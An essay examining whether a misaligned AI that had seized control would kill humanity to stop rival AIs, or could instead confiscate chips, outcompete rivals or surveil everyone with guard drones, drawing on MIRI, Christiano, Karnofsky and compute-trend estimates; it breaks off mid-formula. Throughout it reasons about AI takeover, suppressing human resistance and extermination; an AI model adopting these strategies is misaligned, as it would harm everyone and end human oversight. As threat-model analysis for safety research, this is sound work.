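# Would controlling the chip supply remove a misaligned AI's reason to eliminate humans?

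## The question, and what building a rival AI requires

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one AI system, or several acting together, gains effective control of the world and people cannot take it back. Researchers disagree about what would happen to humanity afterwards. Karnofsky (2022), in the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, counts any outcome in which people end up "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained" as defeat, though these outcomes would be very different for the people involved.

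One reason a misaligned AI might kill humans is to stop them from building a rival. People who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task, could build a second that might threaten the first. A common reply is that the first AI could prevent this without killing anyone. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips that few factories can make, so the AI could take control of those factories and collect the chips already in circulation. Critics point out that the computing required for a dangerous AI keeps falling, so people might stay dangerous even without a chip factory, and that killing them might take fewer resources than guarding them for ever.

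### The scenario

Suppose a misaligned AI has already taken control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This ruling AI may be one system or several acting in coordination. It bears people no malice but doesn't value human lives for their own sake, so it keeps people alive or kills them depending on which serves its other goals.

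Almost any goal would give such an AI a reason to prevent a rival, meaning a second AI that humans build or restart and that could contest its control. It wouldn't need a survival instinct. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces and narrows its opponent's options because doing so helps it win. (MIRI is a Californian nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.) An AI that aims to prove theorems and an AI that aims to fill the galaxy with factories will both achieve more if nobody can switch them off, rewrite their goals or take their resources.

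An AI could also come into conflict with humans without being openly hostile to them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people compete for it. This reasoning is weaker for an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy completely, or that cares only about the near future.

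Unaided humans may be little more than a nuisance to an AI that has already defeated them, but a rival AI could think as fast as the ruling one and copy itself as freely. The rival would compete for the same matter and energy whether it was also misaligned or was an aligned AI trying to return the planet to humans.

### What people would need

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights by running huge numbers of examples through the model and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Inference is the use of the finished model. Compute means both the arithmetic that a computing job takes and the hardware that does it. Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a fractional part. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and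 the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The hardware consists mainly of accelerators, which are chips designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

People who wanted a rival would have to bring together:

- Accelerators, with ordinary computers around them. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US congressional commission on China publishes, notes that a GPU in a data center is usually no use by itself: it needs a host server with a conventional processor, memory, storage and an operating system.
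- Electricity to run the chips and to cool them.
- Methods, meaning the algorithms and software for training a model and running it across many chips.
- Trained weights, or else the data and equipment to produce new ones.
- Skilled people. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, observes that rather few researchers can at present push the frontier forward.
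- Time in which nobody interrupts the work.

How much of each they need depends on whether they train a model or only run one. Bengio and colleagues report that the first and most compute-intensive stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and that developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but "only a few" to run. The weights are also easy to hide, because even those of the largest models that developers have published take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training leaves copies and intermediate versions on many machines, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

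People could therefore create a rival to a ruling AI either by training one from scratch or by running one from saved weights. Just after a takeover, suitable weights would probably still exist, both from earlier versions of the ruling AI, which people might try to retrain, and from models its makers' competitors had been building. A weaker model could be enough to start with. Barnett worries particularly about models that can do AI research, because people could run one on modest hardware and use it to find ways of training a stronger model with less compute.

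Survivors who restarted a model would still be far from able to contest control of the world. Training a model takes much more computing than running it, so whoever holds the large clusters can run a vast number of copies. Karnofsky estimates that the computing used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Survivors with a few GPUs could run one or two.

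A group with few chips can make up for the shortage by running them for longer. The compute of a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed each one sustains, times the duration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and letting nobody keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a data-center GPU from Nvidia) outside monitored buildings. If an H100 sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about half its rated speed, then 10,000 of them reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, while 16 take about four years. A group with only 16 could therefore still finish the run if nobody found it.

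Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 10^24 FLOP out of caution, and they say nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. That unknown scale is the compute floor, the least computing needed to build a dangerous rival with the best methods known at the time. The floor drops whenever somebody finds a more efficient way to train. The relevant methods are those that surviving humans know, could discover or could steal. The ruling AI may know far better ones, but these don't help the survivors unless they leak.

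### Along the chip supply chain

Accelerators are the hardest item on the list to replace. Making them takes a sequence of steps, each controlled by a few firms, and what an AI could stop would depend on which step it controlled.

The sequence begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers, the thin discs of silicon from which chips are cut. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each costs $250 million, according to Reuters' *The $250 million ASML ‘printer’ behind Nvidia’s chips* (2026). ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Older deep ultraviolet machines still print most of the layers on every advanced chip. Whoever controls the supply of lithography machines can stop anyone from equipping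 a new advanced factory, but the effect is slow because installed machines keep printing.

Fabs, the factories that turn wafers into chips, come next. Closing them would cut off the supply of new processors, but only after a delay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the logic die, the part of an accelerator that does the arithmetic, leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished product ships. Closing fabs would also stop production of many chips that aren't used for AI. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output in 2025, and much of the rest went into phones, personal computers and network equipment.

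An AI that controlled high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging could cut off people's supply of new accelerators more selectively, leaving the production of phones and laptops more or less alone, because both go almost entirely into AI chips. An accelerator needs stacks of this memory beside the logic die to feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, since conventional packaging cannot make the connections densely enough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main limit on output in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then took its place. Stopping packaging would also cut off supply faster than stopping an earlier step, since packaging takes place only about eight weeks before shipment.

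All of these links concern chips that have not been made yet. Finished accelerators are mostly in data centers, which hold thousands of them along with servers, networking and cooling. By seizing the data centers, the ruling AI would remove the means for large training runs at once, but it would still have to find and confiscate the chips in universities, offices and homes one site at a time. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

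The last link is the electricity grid. A cluster big enough to train a leading model draws power on an industrial scale, so whoever controls the grid can stop the training by cutting the power. This would do much less to stop a stolen model from running, because a few accelerators draw only a few kilowatts, which a portable generator can supply.

### Ignore, deny or eliminate

The ruling AI has three options. One is to ignore the humans, leave them their chips and factories, and rely on its lead to defeat whatever they build. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) doubts it would do this, because making all of its infrastructure robust against the next superintelligence seems like more work than removing the people who might build one.

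The second option, denial, is to keep humans alive but withhold the chips, power or freedom of action they would need to build a rival. The closest thing to a design for this comes from people who want governments to restrain AI companies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compare several such plans in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* and find that all require substantial control over compute, by tracking chips, monitoring data centers or restricting manufacture. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted also limits research, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually weaken any cap on training.

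These plans are an imperfect guide to what a ruling AI could do. Its task would be easier because it would have no treaty to negotiate and no reason to preserve the commercial benefits of AI for its subjects. But Scher and colleagues envisage a halt of perhaps decades, supported by the major governments. A ruling AI would have to maintain its restrictions for as long as humans existed, and some humans would have strong reasons to evade them.

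The third option is elimination, which means killing all humans, or so many that the survivors could never build a rival. Unlike denial, elimination can't be undone if the AI later changes its mind.

### The denial argument in steps

The case for thinking that denial would be enough runs as follows.

1. The ruling AI does not value human lives for their own sake, and it kills people only where killing serves its goals better than the alternatives do.
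2. The reason for killing at issue is that living humans could build or restart a rival.
3. Nobody can do that without accelerators, and the power to run them, amounting to at least the compute floor.
4. By holding the supply chain and confiscating the chips already sold, the ruling AI can push the computing available to humans below the floor.
5. It can keep that computing below the floor for as long as humans exist. (The counter-argument attacks this premise.)
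6. Doing so costs the ruling AI no more than elimination would, counting any remaining risk as a cost.
7. So the prospect of a rival gives the ruling AI no reason to prefer elimination.

Premises 4 and 5 differ only in the time they cover, and most of the disagreement is about that difference. Let H(t) be the computing that humans could gather in year t without being stopped, and F(t) the compute floor in that year. Premise 4 requires H to be below F once, after the confiscations, while Premise 5 requires it in every later year. Seizing factories and chips lowers H but doesn't stop F from falling. If F keeps falling, the ruling AI has to keep lowering H, from data centers to small clusters and perhaps eventually to single gaming computers. Each step requires searching more places and watching more people, which makes Premise 6 harder to defend as well. If F levels off at a height that only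 a large cluster can reach, Premises 5 and 6 both look much safer.

Even if all six premises hold, step 7 is a conclusion about only one motive, so it does not follow that humans survive. MIRI lists competition for control separately from two other dangers, the extraction of resources that people need to live and the waste and heat of runaway industrial growth. Neither of those depends on whether humans can build anything. A reader could therefore accept the whole denial argument and still expect extinction. It is also possible to reject premise 5 and expect people to live, because the ruling AI might care about them a little, contrary to premise 1.

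## The view that holding the chips is enough

People who expect denial to work have at least three mechanisms in mind, which they sometimes conflate. The ruling AI might withhold the inputs by taking the fabs, data centers and power grids and collecting the accelerators already sold. It might let people keep their computers and rely on having so much more computing power that it could beat anything they trained. Or it might watch people directly, with several AI guards for each person and controls inside every machine. A decline in the compute needed to train a rival AI is a serious problem for a ruling AI that only withholds chips, but a much smaller one for an AI with guards.

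### Withholding the inputs

The case for withholding AI chips rests on their narrow supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes this supply chain as a significant source of leverage for people who want to slow AI down. A ruling AI would have even more of this leverage than a government.

The AI would want most of these assets anyway, because it could use fabs, data centers and power stations to run more copies of itself. It would be unlikely to leave them in human hands even if it had no fear of a rival. Denying chips to humans would therefore add much less work than seizing the whole supply chain would take. The extra work would mainly be collecting the accelerators in offices, universities and homes, which the AI might otherwise have ignored. Any accelerators that people hid would eventually fail, and people could not replace them without fabs.

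The view is also attractive because the AI would need to know little about people. It wouldn't have to read their messages or judge their intentions, because even someone with a brilliant new training method is harmless for the time being without chips to run it on. Governments use similar reasoning when they control enriched uranium and plutonium to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The basic principles of a bomb are public, but the material is very hard to produce.

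Denying people chips is less secure than denying them uranium, because physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute floor depends on methods that people can improve. If the floor fell far enough, the AI would have to take ordinary computers as well, then perhaps phones and the electronics in cars, eventually dismantling the civilization it had meant to leave alone.

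### Relying on overwhelming superiority

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, doubts that the AI would even need to stop people from building computers. The commenter argues that once the AI had far more compute than anyone could obtain on Earth, it could easily defeat any AI that people trained with their much smaller resources. It would be like a superpower facing an opponent far behind in technology, with many ways to deal with a threat and no need to watch for one especially closely.

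Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, while the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would therefore have about two billion times as much power as people could get by covering the entire planet with perfect solar panels. If both sides computed equally efficiently, the AI could run two billion copies of itself for each copy of a rival that needed as much computation. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* similarly argues, on a smaller scale, that AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower people if they came to outnumber them, had more resources and acted together. A lone rival would face the same disadvantage, however clever it was.

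Superiority affects F, the compute floor for a dangerous rival, rather than H, the computing that people can gather. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach any level of ability, but as the ruling AI grows more powerful, a rival needs more ability to threaten it. If the ruling AI grows fast enough, F rises over the years, and people can own more and more computers without becoming a threat. An AI that relies on superiority therefore becomes more secure over time, while an AI that only withholds chips probably doesn't.

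An AI that had only just taken over would not have a huge lead in computing. It would hold Earth's data centers and little else, and a model that people restarted in the first year might not be so far behind it. The commenter's argument also assumes that such a lead would keep the AI safe. Critics doubt this because they don't know how well a much smaller superintelligence could fight.

### Are weak humans worth killing?

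Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) draws a similar conclusion from human weakness. He accepts Karnofsky's claim that very powerful AIs could defeat all of humanity, but argues that they would gain little by doing so, because people would pose no real threat to their power. He compares the idea that AIs must get rid of humans to the idea that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos has a reason to steal from a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens him.

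This view is part of a larger argument that AIs probably won't seize the world by force. Barnett thinks an AI would compare an attempted takeover with getting rich through lawful trade. War consumes resources and might end in defeat. An AI that took everything humans owned would also weaken the property rules that protect it from other AIs. Barnett gives the example of people over 80. The rest of society could easily take their wealth, but everyone else would then have reason to wonder whether they were next.

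Most of that argument doesn't apply once an AI rules the world. Barnett allows a possible exception for an agent vastly more powerful than everyone else combined, including other AIs, and a ruling AI could well be one. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article that uses game theory, is more pessimistic than Barnett even about the period before a takeover. In its models, humans and AIs by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict badly harms both. The article proposes changing those incentives by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, but after a takeover no independent court could hold the ruling AI to a contract.

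The narrower point that weak people aren't worth killing still applies. Another participant in one of Barnett's discussions, who disagreed with him about much else, also saw no strong reason for AIs to go out of their way to kill humans who didn't resist them at all. That reasoning wouldn't cover people who were secretly training a rival AI, because they would be resisting.

The narrow point has two gaps when applied to a ruling AI. Human weakness reduces both what the AI would gain by killing people and the effort it would take, so weakness alone doesn't settle whether the gain exceeds the effort. Barnett's comparison also assumes that the weak party stays weak. A minimum-wage worker won't quickly build a second Amazon, but the worry about surviving humans is that they could create something much stronger than themselves. His point therefore helps the case for denial only if the AI has some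 other way to keep rivals weak or prevent them from existing.

### Guarding people directly

Soares considered something like this and thought it a poor option. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that taking humans apart for materials sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that could detect and shut down every attempt to create a rival while the humans tried to subvert the system.

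A commenter replied to the post that the monitoring would take few resources. Several superintelligent AI police for every human would use little compared with the humans' own metabolism, and the total would be far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The AI wouldn't have to invent anything new, because the guards would be copies of the secure AI and robotic systems it already used everywhere else. They could also do useful work, such as looking after the humans' habitat and running its technical infrastructure.

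In a separate exchange, a commenter described how such guards might work. Many small, superintelligent drones would watch each person continually and could restrain any physical action, and the AI would put controls in all computers and robots. People could otherwise go about their lives, with great wealth and advanced technology. The guards would stop them from making anything that could damage the AI's civilization. The commenter's example was vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads outward, destroying everything it reaches.

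The claim about metabolic energy use looks plausible on a rough estimate. 80,000 Hours' interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* notes that the human brain runs on just 20 watts. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses a little under 100 watts. If AI hardware became as efficient as the brain, five guards of human-level intelligence would need about 100 watts to think, roughly what the person they guard needs to live. Superintelligent guards might need more, and the drones would use extra energy to move. But feeding a person takes far more than 100 watts of sunlight, because crops turn only about one percent of it into food.

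Current hardware is much less efficient than this. A single H100 can draw 700 watts, so the estimate applies to a ruling AI with much better machines than exist today. Even then, five guards for each of eight billion people would use about 800 gigawatts. That is more than a fifth of the electricity the world now generates, a large share for an AI limited to Earth's present power stations. For an AI that captured the Sun's whole output, it would be about two quadrillionths of the supply.

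An important advantage of guards over confiscation is that the AI doesn't need to know where the compute floor is. If somebody tries to train a model on a gaming computer, the guards can stop them whether or not the model would have been dangerous. But guards might not notice a discovery somebody made entirely in their head, and critics doubt that guards could contain inventive people forever. People would also lose nearly all their privacy and much of their freedom, which Karnofsky would count as defeat even if everybody survived.

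### Christiano's estimates

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, asking how many more resources an AI could get by killing humans. His own guess is between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

Sparing humans would burden an AI mainly by delaying it. If it developed as fast as possible, it would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally, so it would have to go more slowly to keep them alive. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable enough for people to survive would delay the AI by more like a month than a year. On a view he associates with MIRI but finds implausible, the delay would be only hours or days.

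A month's delay matters so little because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach only gradually. If those losses were spread evenly over ten billion years, an AI that set out a month later would lose roughly one part in 120 billion of the galaxies it could have reached, which is within Christiano's range. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about half a billionth of the Sun's output, and a much smaller share of the AI's resources once it had spread to other stars.

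Christiano also argues that even a moderately advanced civilization could guard against humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources, and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity would seriously inconvenience it. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year. For an AI with the Sun's full output, a trillionth would be about 380 terawatts, or roughly twenty times the power that human civilization uses today.

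Christiano's security figures are guesses, and he doesn't say what period they cover. A one-in-a-billion chance of a serious incident over the whole future is negligible, but the same chance every year would make at least one incident more likely than not over a billion years. The possible damage matters too. If the AI could lose everything in a serious incident, a one-in-a-billion risk would amount to an expected loss of a billionth of its resources, a thousand times the trillionth spent on security. Nearly all the expected loss from denial would then come from the rare failures.

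Showing that an AI could deny humans chips using few resources doesn't show that it would choose to. Killing everyone might also take very few resources, and an AI that doesn't value human lives at all would pick whichever option took less, even if both took far less than a billionth of what it had.

Christiano himself, however, argues that when an AI has so little else to gain or lose, even a tiny preference for or against human survival will decide what it does. He therefore thinks people should argue about whether an AI would have such a preference. Soares answered that the post was only meant to explain why an AI utterly indifferent to people would kill them. So they are partly discussing different AIs, and Christiano's numbers are much more reassuring about one that cares slightly about people than about one that doesn't care at all.

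Christiano also doesn't think denying humans chips would always be the easy option. He says killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a weak AI, which might struggle to stop humans from being a threat any other way. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, mostly for reasons other than the fear that survivors would build a rival.

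### If chip control fails

A ruling AI might fail to keep people short of computing power, either because too many accelerators stay hidden or because new methods let people manage with very few. If it had relied only on withholding chips, it would then have no protection. Superior capability could still protect it even if people had chips, but only if it had already become far more capable than anything they could build.

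Guards look like the most robust of the three. They could stop somebody who owned all the necessary hardware, even if a rival trained on that hardware would have been a match for the ruling AI. But the AI would have to build, power and maintain tens of billions of reliable machines, and be confident that people could never deceive the guards or capture one and use its hardware.

This ranking makes chip control seem less useful than it would be, because it ignores timing. Just after a takeover, the AI would not have the Sun's output or billions of drones, but it could fairly quickly occupy the fabs and large data centers and start collecting loose accelerators. Premise 5 of the denial argument requires people's computing to stay below the floor for as long as humans exist, but confiscation only has to work until the AI has enough guards, or a big enough lead, to replace it. If that took ten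 years and the compute floor took thirty to fall within reach of hidden chips, the fall would come too late to help the survivors.

The dangerous case for humans is the reverse, where the floor falls quickly and the AI's industry grows slowly. The AI would see its control of the chips losing value before it had anything to replace it. Christiano thinks a weak AI might resort to killing in a similar situation, although an AI whose industry grew that slowly might still depend on human workers.

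## The view that any surviving humans remain a threat

An AI could withhold chips, outgrow every rival or post guards, but all of these would leave people alive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He argues that an indifferent AI would find killing people less work than either hardening its infrastructure against the next superintelligence or monitoring people who were trying to defeat the monitors.

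Killing looks easy in this comparison partly because Soares describes the AI as taking people apart for their materials, having already argued that it would want the energy stored in living things. Doing so would also remove future rivals with no extra effort. An AI with no use for people's atoms would have to kill them purely for security, and Soares says little about whether killing would still be the easier option. He does suggest that fear of rivals could make an AI kill people sooner. If it still found them useful as trading partners, it might otherwise keep them until it could build something better, but killing them earlier would stop them from creating other AIs.

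He also assumes that the ruling AI would not have hardened its infrastructure for other reasons. One commenter objected that the post seems to describe a world run by a single AI. If several AIs share control, each already faces superintelligences it did not build and has probably built defences against them. Another commenter answered that AIs could agree to divide everything up and leave humans out of the negotiations. A third pointed to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly while conquering everyone else. AIs that kept the peace through such an agreement would still have reason to fear a new AI that was not part of it.

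MIRI argues that an AI is likely to eliminate its rivals if it has an easy way to do so and would never have to worry about them again. Controlling the chip supply can't permanently remove the threat, because people could still run hidden model weights on unregistered GPUs. If the AI killed everyone, it could stop looking for both. It is harder to judge whether killing everyone would be easy. An attack on eight billion people could partly fail and leave survivors who were hidden, armed and certain of the AI's intentions.

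Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, don't rely only on rivals to argue that AI would cause human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) recounts the main argument of their book without mentioning rivals. In the comments on his earlier post, Soares considered an outcome much like denial, in which humanity is permanently confined to the solar system and limited to a low level of technology. He gave it a low probability, but he thought the question was off topic and didn't argue it there.

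### How confiscation becomes monitoring

Soares does not consider seizing the chip factories as an alternative. This seems far easier than monitoring everyone, so his argument defeats the case for chip control only if controlling chips would eventually require monitoring everyone too. The reason to think it would is that the minimum computing power needed to build a superintelligence is falling. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this problem in the online supplement to their book, although there they are discussing how governments could prevent a first superintelligence.

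Proponents of this view think chip control would work for now, but they don't expect that to last. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says governments could probably find every data center that matters as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. *Why a research ban?* points to a single 2017 paper whose algorithm made it practical to train useful AIs on specialised commercial chips and set off the boom in language models. If further discoveries made powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware, preventing it would take onerous measures that would fail sooner. Proponents don't know how many breakthroughs separate present AIs from ones smart enough to build smarter AIs, and say it could be one or five.

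A ban on large training runs would not stop such discoveries. As Yudkowsky and Soares note in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, people could study existing language models and use what they learned about intelligence to invent methods that evade the monitors. No law can stop a researcher from thinking about algorithms in private. A ruling AI would therefore have to collect saved models as well as GPUs, and then find out what people were working on. Soares considers such pervasive monitoring harder than killing.

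All this holds only if survivors could keep improving their methods. Researchers now test ideas by running experiments on many chips. Without those chips, people would have to rely on thought and on trials with weak machines, and progress might become very slow. By the supplement's estimate, only hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people have the skills to advance the algorithms. A ruling AI could isolate or kill them and spare everyone else. That might delay the threat by a generation, but the world has tens of millions of software engineers, and some could learn the field from whatever books and code remained.

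Governments enforcing a ban on AI development could expect more cooperation than a ruling AI could. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people. The remaining 0.1 percent of eight billion is eight million, though few of them would have any relevant skill. But much of the support for a ban on superintelligence comes from people who understand that a superintelligence could kill them and their families. After a takeover, that fear would deter people much less. They might see a rival AI as their only chance of freedom, and anyone who expected to die anyway would risk little by trying to build one. But the ruling AI could also watch people in ways that no democracy would tolerate.

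### What the threat has to cost

Surviving humans' ability to build a rival AI would not matter if the ruling AI hopelessly outmatched any such rival. A LessWrong participant argued against assuming this, while accepting that the gap in resources would be enormous. The participant wrote that an army of a billion soldiers would find a hundred enemy soldiers barely a nuisance in a head-to-head battle, but was less confident that this would hold for a superintelligence with a trillion times as much compute as a smaller one.

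The comparison with soldiers could mislead because a small rival might not fight head to head. It might find a flaw in software that every copy of the ruling AI runs, and having more copies would not protect against that. It might also improve quickly. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as humans and do about two hundred years of work every week. Guards who discovered a rival a week late could face something much more capable than the program they had been looking for. But a superintelligence like that would need a lot of hardware, and the ruling AI would have had far more time and computing power to find its own flaws first.

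Nine days later the participant added that they thought the smaller AI was unlikely to threaten the ruling AI's existence. But they said the argument for killing requires only that the ruling AI would lose notably more from the threat than from killing all the humans.

This is a good answer to the claim that people would be too weak to be worth killing. Christiano and Matthew Barnett both stress how little danger people would pose, but even a small danger can be worth removing if removing it takes fewer resources than the AI would expect to lose by leaving it. The participant, however, found that expected loss confusing to estimate, and said only that it might be many orders of magnitude larger than the resources needed for killing. It might also be smaller. A ruling AI would presumably have a much better estimate, and human confusion is no evidence of whether that estimate would favor killing.

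The argument also depends on living humans being worth almost nothing to the AI, either as helpers or for their own sake. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that human help would handicap a superintelligence at nearly everything, as it already handicaps AI at chess, where a human and an AI playing together do better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that even an AI with some wish to preserve humanity would probably want to change it, just as people who love nature might still remove its most agonising parasites.

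If the AI could edit people, though, it might remove their ability or desire to build a rival AI and then keep them with hardly any guards. The fear of rivals would then give it a reason to change human nature, but not to kill everyone. Soares would not accept this as a reply. He told Christiano that he does not count it as sparing humanity if the AI builds some optimised facsimile of it.

### Guarding people for ever

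The participant's different objection to the proposal that superintelligent drones watch every person was that they doubted the drones could contain people for 10^36 years, a figure they remembered for how long life could last in this universe. In that time, someone like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician, might work out the basics of programming a superintelligence in his head and share them. People might then find a hidden place to run it, or a physical medium for computing that the drones weren't tracking. They might also have children with far greater abilities, or discover something else about the world that gave them an advantage.

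Guards looking for chips could miss a computer made of something else. People have built calculating machines out of gears and even flowing water. These machines are far too slow for AI, however, so the objection holds only if humans could hide a fast computer made without chips, or find an AI method that requires extremely little computing.

Over a long enough time, even a very reliable system looks unsafe. The hazard rate is the chance that denial fails in a given year, if it has held until then. If that rate never changes, failure is practically certain eventually. For denial to have a 99 percent chance of lasting the roughly five billion years that the Sun has left, the hazard rate would have to be about two in a trillion. For the same chance of lasting 10^36 years, it would have to be about one in 10^38.

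But the hazard rate could fall. Suppose it starts at one in ten thousand a year and halves every century, because the AI's technology improves while people's stands still. The chance that the guards ever fail is then below two percent. The objection therefore assumes that people's ingenuity roughly keeps pace with the guards'. This assumption is doubtful if the AI controls what people can build and learn, but more plausible if the system contains a flaw that people eventually notice and the AI never does.

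The ruling AI could also guard people for as long as that worked and kill them later if guarding them became difficult, so a threat they might pose in the remote future is a weak reason to kill them now. Waiting would carry some risk, because the first sign of failure might be a rival AI that was already running.

The AI could also let everyone live out their lives but prevent them from having children, and the guards could then stop after about a century. Humanity would still go extinct, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, does not count an outcome as killing if everyone lives a normal lifespan and human civilization then ends.

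This disagreement is partly about what would be worth saving. The participant thought that if people survived only as long as the Sun, essentially as much value would be lost as in extinction. But for someone concerned with whether their grandchildren would live, five billion years of reliable guards would be a very good outcome.

### Between safety and extermination

Greenblatt, commenting on Soares's post, first estimated a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover. He later lowered this to perhaps 20 percent, with a 40 percent chance that it would kill more than half. A critic who replied to him thinks intermediate death tolls are much less likely. The critic expects that either relatively few people or nearly everyone would die, mainly because people facing ruin would fight back.

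The critic imagines people watching the AI's industry heat the planet until the oceans start to boil, and mounting a desperate resistance. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die while the rest lived on, the AI would need an oddly balanced preference for human survival, strong enough to make it disempower people without killing them, which would probably take more resources, but too weak to make it avoid billions of accidental deaths. The survivors would also have to cause so little trouble that the AI let them live.

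Two analogies support this picture. The first is that societies can often limit the damage from an attack or an epidemic until their defences break down, and then deaths rise steeply. A pandemic may kill more than ten times as many people once hospitals and drug production fail, and massacres may follow the defeat of an army. The second analogy is to airliner accidents. The critic says roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35 or 50 percent.

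Neither analogy is close. Everyone on an airliner goes through the same crash, but people are spread across the planet and would face an attack in very different conditions. Defeat also doesn't have to end in massacre, since the Allies had complete control of Germany and Japan after 1945 and did not exterminate their people. But the Allies placed some value on those people's lives and wanted both countries as partners, and the kind of ruling AI Soares describes would have neither motive for restraint.

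The critic also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its interests so carefully, saying that when present models defy humans, they have usually been hallucinating or have adopted a malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. Nobody could then predict its behaviour by estimating the resources that guards would require, and securing the chip supply would not make people safe from it.

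Overall, the critic sees a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than one percent of people and an 8 percent chance that it kills between one and 99 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers extinction and cases where a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like conditions. If a takeover happens, the critic expects about 89 percent of people to die. These numbers are consistent if the chance of a takeover is about 37 percent and almost all the outcomes with few deaths involve no takeover. On that reading, more than a fifth of takeovers still fall in the supposedly narrow range between one and 99 percent killed. Almost none leave nearly everyone alive, the outcome that believers in denial expect.

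That last estimate depends on how hard people would resist, and that depends on what the AI took from them. People have nothing to lose by fighting an AI that threatens to boil the oceans, but they would still have a great deal to lose if it took only accelerators, which most people would never have owned. An AI that started with chip control might therefore meet much less resistance than the critic imagines. If the compute floor later fell so far that the AI had to take the computers that run hospitals and food deliveries, many more people would have a reason to fight. The AI would then need to guard people more closely, and guarding them would be harder.

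## How much computing a rival would need, and how fast that falls

How soon a ruling AI would have to move from confiscating accelerators to confiscating ordinary computers depends on how high the compute floor is now and how fast it falls. Nobody can measure the floor directly, because that would require building an AI that could contest control of the world and then finding the least computing needed to build it again.

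Researchers can estimate how much computing a rival would need in two ways. They can use the largest training runs so far as a rough guide to what a dangerous model would take today, and lower that figure each year as methods improve. This gives a high but falling minimum. They can also estimate how much computing a human brain does while a person grows up and learns to do science, which suggests that the minimum could eventually be very low.

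### Measuring better methods

Researchers describe a better method by how much computing it saves. If an old method takes 10^20 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one takes 10^19, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If such gains arrive steadily, the floor after t years is

F(t) = F(0) × 2^(−t/T)

where T is the time in which the need halves. A threefold gain every year means that the need halves about every seven and a half months.

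The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using scores for how well each model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles or a standard collection of newspaper text. They began with a formula for a model's prediction error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

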